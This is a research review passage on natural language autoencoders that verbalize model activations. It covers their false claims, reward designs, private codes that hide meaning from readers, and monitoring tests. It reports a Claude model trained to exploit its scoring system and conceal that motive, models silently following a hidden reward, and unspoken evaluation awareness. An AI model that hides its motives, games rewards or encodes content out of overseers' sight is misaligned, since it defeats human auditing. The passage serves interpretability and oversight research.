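Some claims in a description are about the text the model was reading, so people can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the passage does not mention. With Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the descriptions'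 writing got worse.

Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor depends mainly on what the text means. The false claims therefore do not seem to be a secret code between the two models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time to see which ones the reconstructor depends on. Removing true claims hurt the rebuilding more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated false ones. This would be expected if a wrong detail can still point to the right subject, as when a description names the wrong Korean king but still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. They also note that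 training did not reduce false claims, though it might have been expected to if true claims help the rebuilding more.

They advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

### Starting from implausible descriptions

If the score selected accurate descriptions, training should correct descriptions that start out inaccurate. Zhang and Turner tested this in an experiment cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026). They trained one NLA for the language model Qwen2.5 7B in the normal way. For a second, they had Claude write implausible descriptions for the initial supervised training. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA had an explained variance of 0.70 and the second had 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims each NLA made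 about 1,000 new texts. It rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

Reinforcement learning slightly raised the share of plausible claims from the implausible NLA, which started at 0.08%. But it made the normal NLA's share much lower than the 21% measured after the supervised start.

The score does filter out some content. In a simpler experiment, Zhang and Turner added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every starting description. The verbalizer learned to repeat it but stopped within the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish activations. Zhang and Turner also worked affectionate references to Carthage into the descriptions as metaphors. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of descriptions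 still mentioned the city. An invented detail that changes with the text can survive because it may carry information even though it is false.

The paper offers two explanations for the high score of the implausible NLA. One is that a few true fragments account for most of the score. Even when Claude was told to invent content, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that removing the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other paragraphs has little effect. An NLA trained to write only that final paragraph scored 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn. They might share a vague theme with the text, or differ from text to text in a way people would not notice.

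A follow-up experiment started the verbalizer on quotations of the last 64 tokens instead of descriptions. This run also ended at 0.67, and the verbalizer's texts were mostly invented passages, often with roughly the right subject or tone. The researcher described this as a quick test and had limited confidence in it.

All these results come from one small model and 20,000 documents. Larger NLAs can be more accurate, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show. But the Opus NLA had an explained variance of 0.61, lower than both Qwen scores, so explained variance is a poor guide to which of two NLAs makes more true claims.

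### More explained variance, more false claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked the quality of descriptions while training NLAs for three open models. Another language model graded the descriptions. Their index of defects combines the share of checkable claims that the source text contradicts or does not support with the number of writing faults, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions. The index rose with explained variance, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus 8B.

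Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so these figures don't show that better rebuilding causes the defects. Lek and colleagues leave open whether the two must occur together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in Claude's NLAs stayed flat, so the increase may also depend on the model or the grading method.

The descriptions became more useful at the same time. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give different answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. A judge saw only a description of either the right text or its partner. Early on, the right description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as likely as the partner's description did. Later, it made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as likely. Most of this increase came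 from the partner's description becoming more misleading. The right description made the correct answer only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely as it was with no description at first, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely later.

### Information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues also proved that some true information cannot improve the score. Suppose the reconstructor returns a vector u. Since h and u both have length 1,

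‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u.

Now take the average over all the activations for which the verbalizer might write the text z, and let μ(z) be their mean. The average error is 2 − 2 μ(z)·u, which is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ(z). The best possible error is therefore

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

The reward for a text depends only on the mean of the possible activations given that text. A text that narrows down the possible activations without changing their mean gets no extra reward, however good the reconstructor is.

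The paper's example has four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The first two rows of the table come from the paper, and the other two show descriptions that do earn a reward.

| Description | Possible activations | Mean | Best average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (½, ½) | 0.59 |
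| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possibilities, but only the second lowers the error.

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, called Flow-NLA. They add random noise to the activation and give the reconstructor both the noisy version and the description. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise at many noise levels. Suppose the true activation is "right" and the noisy version lies about midway between "right" and "up". The word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor, because it rules out "up".

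The next table compares standard training with Flow-NLA. The accuracy column shows how often a judge could identify properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 80% | 84% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80% | 72% | 0.99 |
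| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84% | 78% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 84% | 61% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 78% | 81% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78% | 73% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced the defects with little loss of information, although for two of the three models the judge became slightly worse at predicting whether the model would answer or refuse a request. Most checkable claims were still unsupported. The proof doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it is about true information that goes unrewarded, not false claims that get rewarded. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

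Rewarding truth directly can make descriptions vague. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward accurate claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by producing less specific descriptions. Given an announcement of a Korean language event at Cornell, a standard NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the extra reward described an academic event, probably at a university, that involved Korean language or culture. Applying the reward for only 50 rounds at the end of training made claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

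### Auditing each claim

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests whether each claim in a description is true and whether the reconstructor uses it. To test use, Dingeto replaces the claim with a false alternative, keeps the rest of the description the same, and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. If the reconstruction does not get worse, the score does not support that claim, even if the claim is true.

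Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstructor detectably used only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected only 28% of cases in a check with a topic that the activation was known to encode. The descriptions' overall subject seems to account for most of the score. Reconstruction still worked with paraphrased descriptions but failed when Dingeto masked the content words.

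Part of the reason may be that the activations contain less information about specific facts than about the general subject. Simple probes recovered the specific facts only about a third as well. If a name is not in the activation, the verbalizer can only guess it, and the guess does little to help the reconstructor rebuild the original activation.

A reconstructor can also use false claims to rebuild an activation. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market listings, where the content of every activation is known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on wording whose ordinary meaning was false. For instance, a verbalizer might write "red" whenever the activation encodes "blue", and the reconstructor would learn to interpret "red" as "blue". Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor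 that had not trained with that verbalizer. The share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

Private codes seem to be less of a problem in the released NLAs. Denamganaï had one NLA's reconstructor compare another's descriptions with candidate accounts of a conversation. The outside reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own on Qwen's descriptions. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the outside one on Gemma's descriptions, though not in every test.

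Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that simple probes can read chosen content from its activations. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, this raised the share of true words in a new verbalizer's statements about that content from 6% to about 45%. The method can't help with content that nobody chose, and it requires further training of the model.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

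Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a philosophical account of why false descriptions can pass the test. They imagine a description that makes two claims. The first is that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first is enough for the reconstructor to pick out the activation, the score would be the same if the second were missing or wrong.

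If the second part does affect the rebuilding, it raises the score when it moves the estimate closer to the target, whether or not it is true. Šekrst and Geld interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment this way. Related false claims helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness. True claims about a text help most because they are usually the closest. The experiment covered only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about claims about what the model is doing.

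Denamganaï gives a mathematical version of the argument. If we swap "cat" and "dog" in everything an NLA's verbalizer writes, then swap them back before the reconstructor reads the text, the rebuilt activations and their scores stay exactly the same, but a person reading the descriptions sees the wrong animal named. The same is true for any NLA and any reversible relabelling, so no score, however high, can guarantee what a reader will learn. The supervised start and the penalty make such a wholesale swap unlikely in practice. Denamganaï accepts that high scores and useful descriptions could still correlate among the NLAs people actually train.

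### What a reader can still learn

A description with a false detail can still be useful. Denamganaï tested how much a monitor could learn from NLA descriptions about 96 conversations with Qwen2.5 7B and 93 with Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, then edited it into up to eight fluent alternatives with one or two false claims. The monitor, another language model, had to pick the true account. Some accounts are easier to spot than others even without evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the monitor descriptions from the wrong conversation as a random control. On the resulting scale, 0% means the right description helped no more than one from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect result.

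The monitor scored 12% with Qwen's descriptions and about 25% with Gemma's, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Telling which of several conversations an account belonged to was much easier, and monitors using Qwen's NLA scored 58% to 74%. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction, because the descriptions identified an activation much better than they separated true accounts of it from false ones. But the small gains were statistically significant, so Šekrst and Geld should not conclude that the descriptions are uninformative. Other tools did no better. The logit lens scored at most 7%, and a model trained to answer questions about activations scored 19% with Gemma when asked for a general description.

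A reader can learn what a conversation says without an NLA, so tests on facts that the conversation does not settle matter more. Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions reveal when a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint shows whether it did. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information. Bazzani and Mossing found no improvement on a similar test after the first 100 rounds of training. They also cite a study in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

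Bazzani and Mossing found more encouraging results when they prompted the language model Qwen3 8B to guess a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions therefore conveyed some information that was in the model's activations but that it did not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage may be specific to weaker models.

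With more training, scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer rose and then declined, while the reward for rebuilding the activation kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops information that contributes little to rebuilding, even if an auditor would want it. Someone who chose the final version because it had the highest explained variance would have picked a worse tool for those two tasks than an earlier version.

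Anthropic reports a test closer to real use, in which researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor then tried to discover this hidden motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one.

### Interventions behind the case studies

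Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on the rebuilding score for their published examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The NLA descriptions at the end of that line suggest that the model already plans to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description so that it referred to a mouse, with "habit" changed to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

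Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text).

Adding a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at that position changed the ending to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

This edit put the word "mouse" into the text, so it might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random direction had less effect.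 However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The researchers used other kinds of evidence for two further cases. When a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found examples with the prompt translated into English but the response left untranslated.

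The evidence is less direct for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nobody can observe that recognition, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. These mentions became more frequent when the researchers pushed activations in a direction associated with being tested, and less frequent when they pushed the opposite way. Making prompts more realistic also generally reduced the mentions. In 7 of 16 evaluations, descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned it in its own output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

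Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state follows these changes, but not that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial wording or a benchmark's format could respond the same way. They likewise argue that the reward experiment shows that the edited state influences the choice of number, but not that the state is a belief.

They propose testing the part of a description that says what an activation does. A researcher would edit that part and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does not, the researcher should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. For evaluation awareness, the edit would have to distinguish a belief about being tested from a response to artificial wording,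 and the two explanations would have to predict different behaviour.
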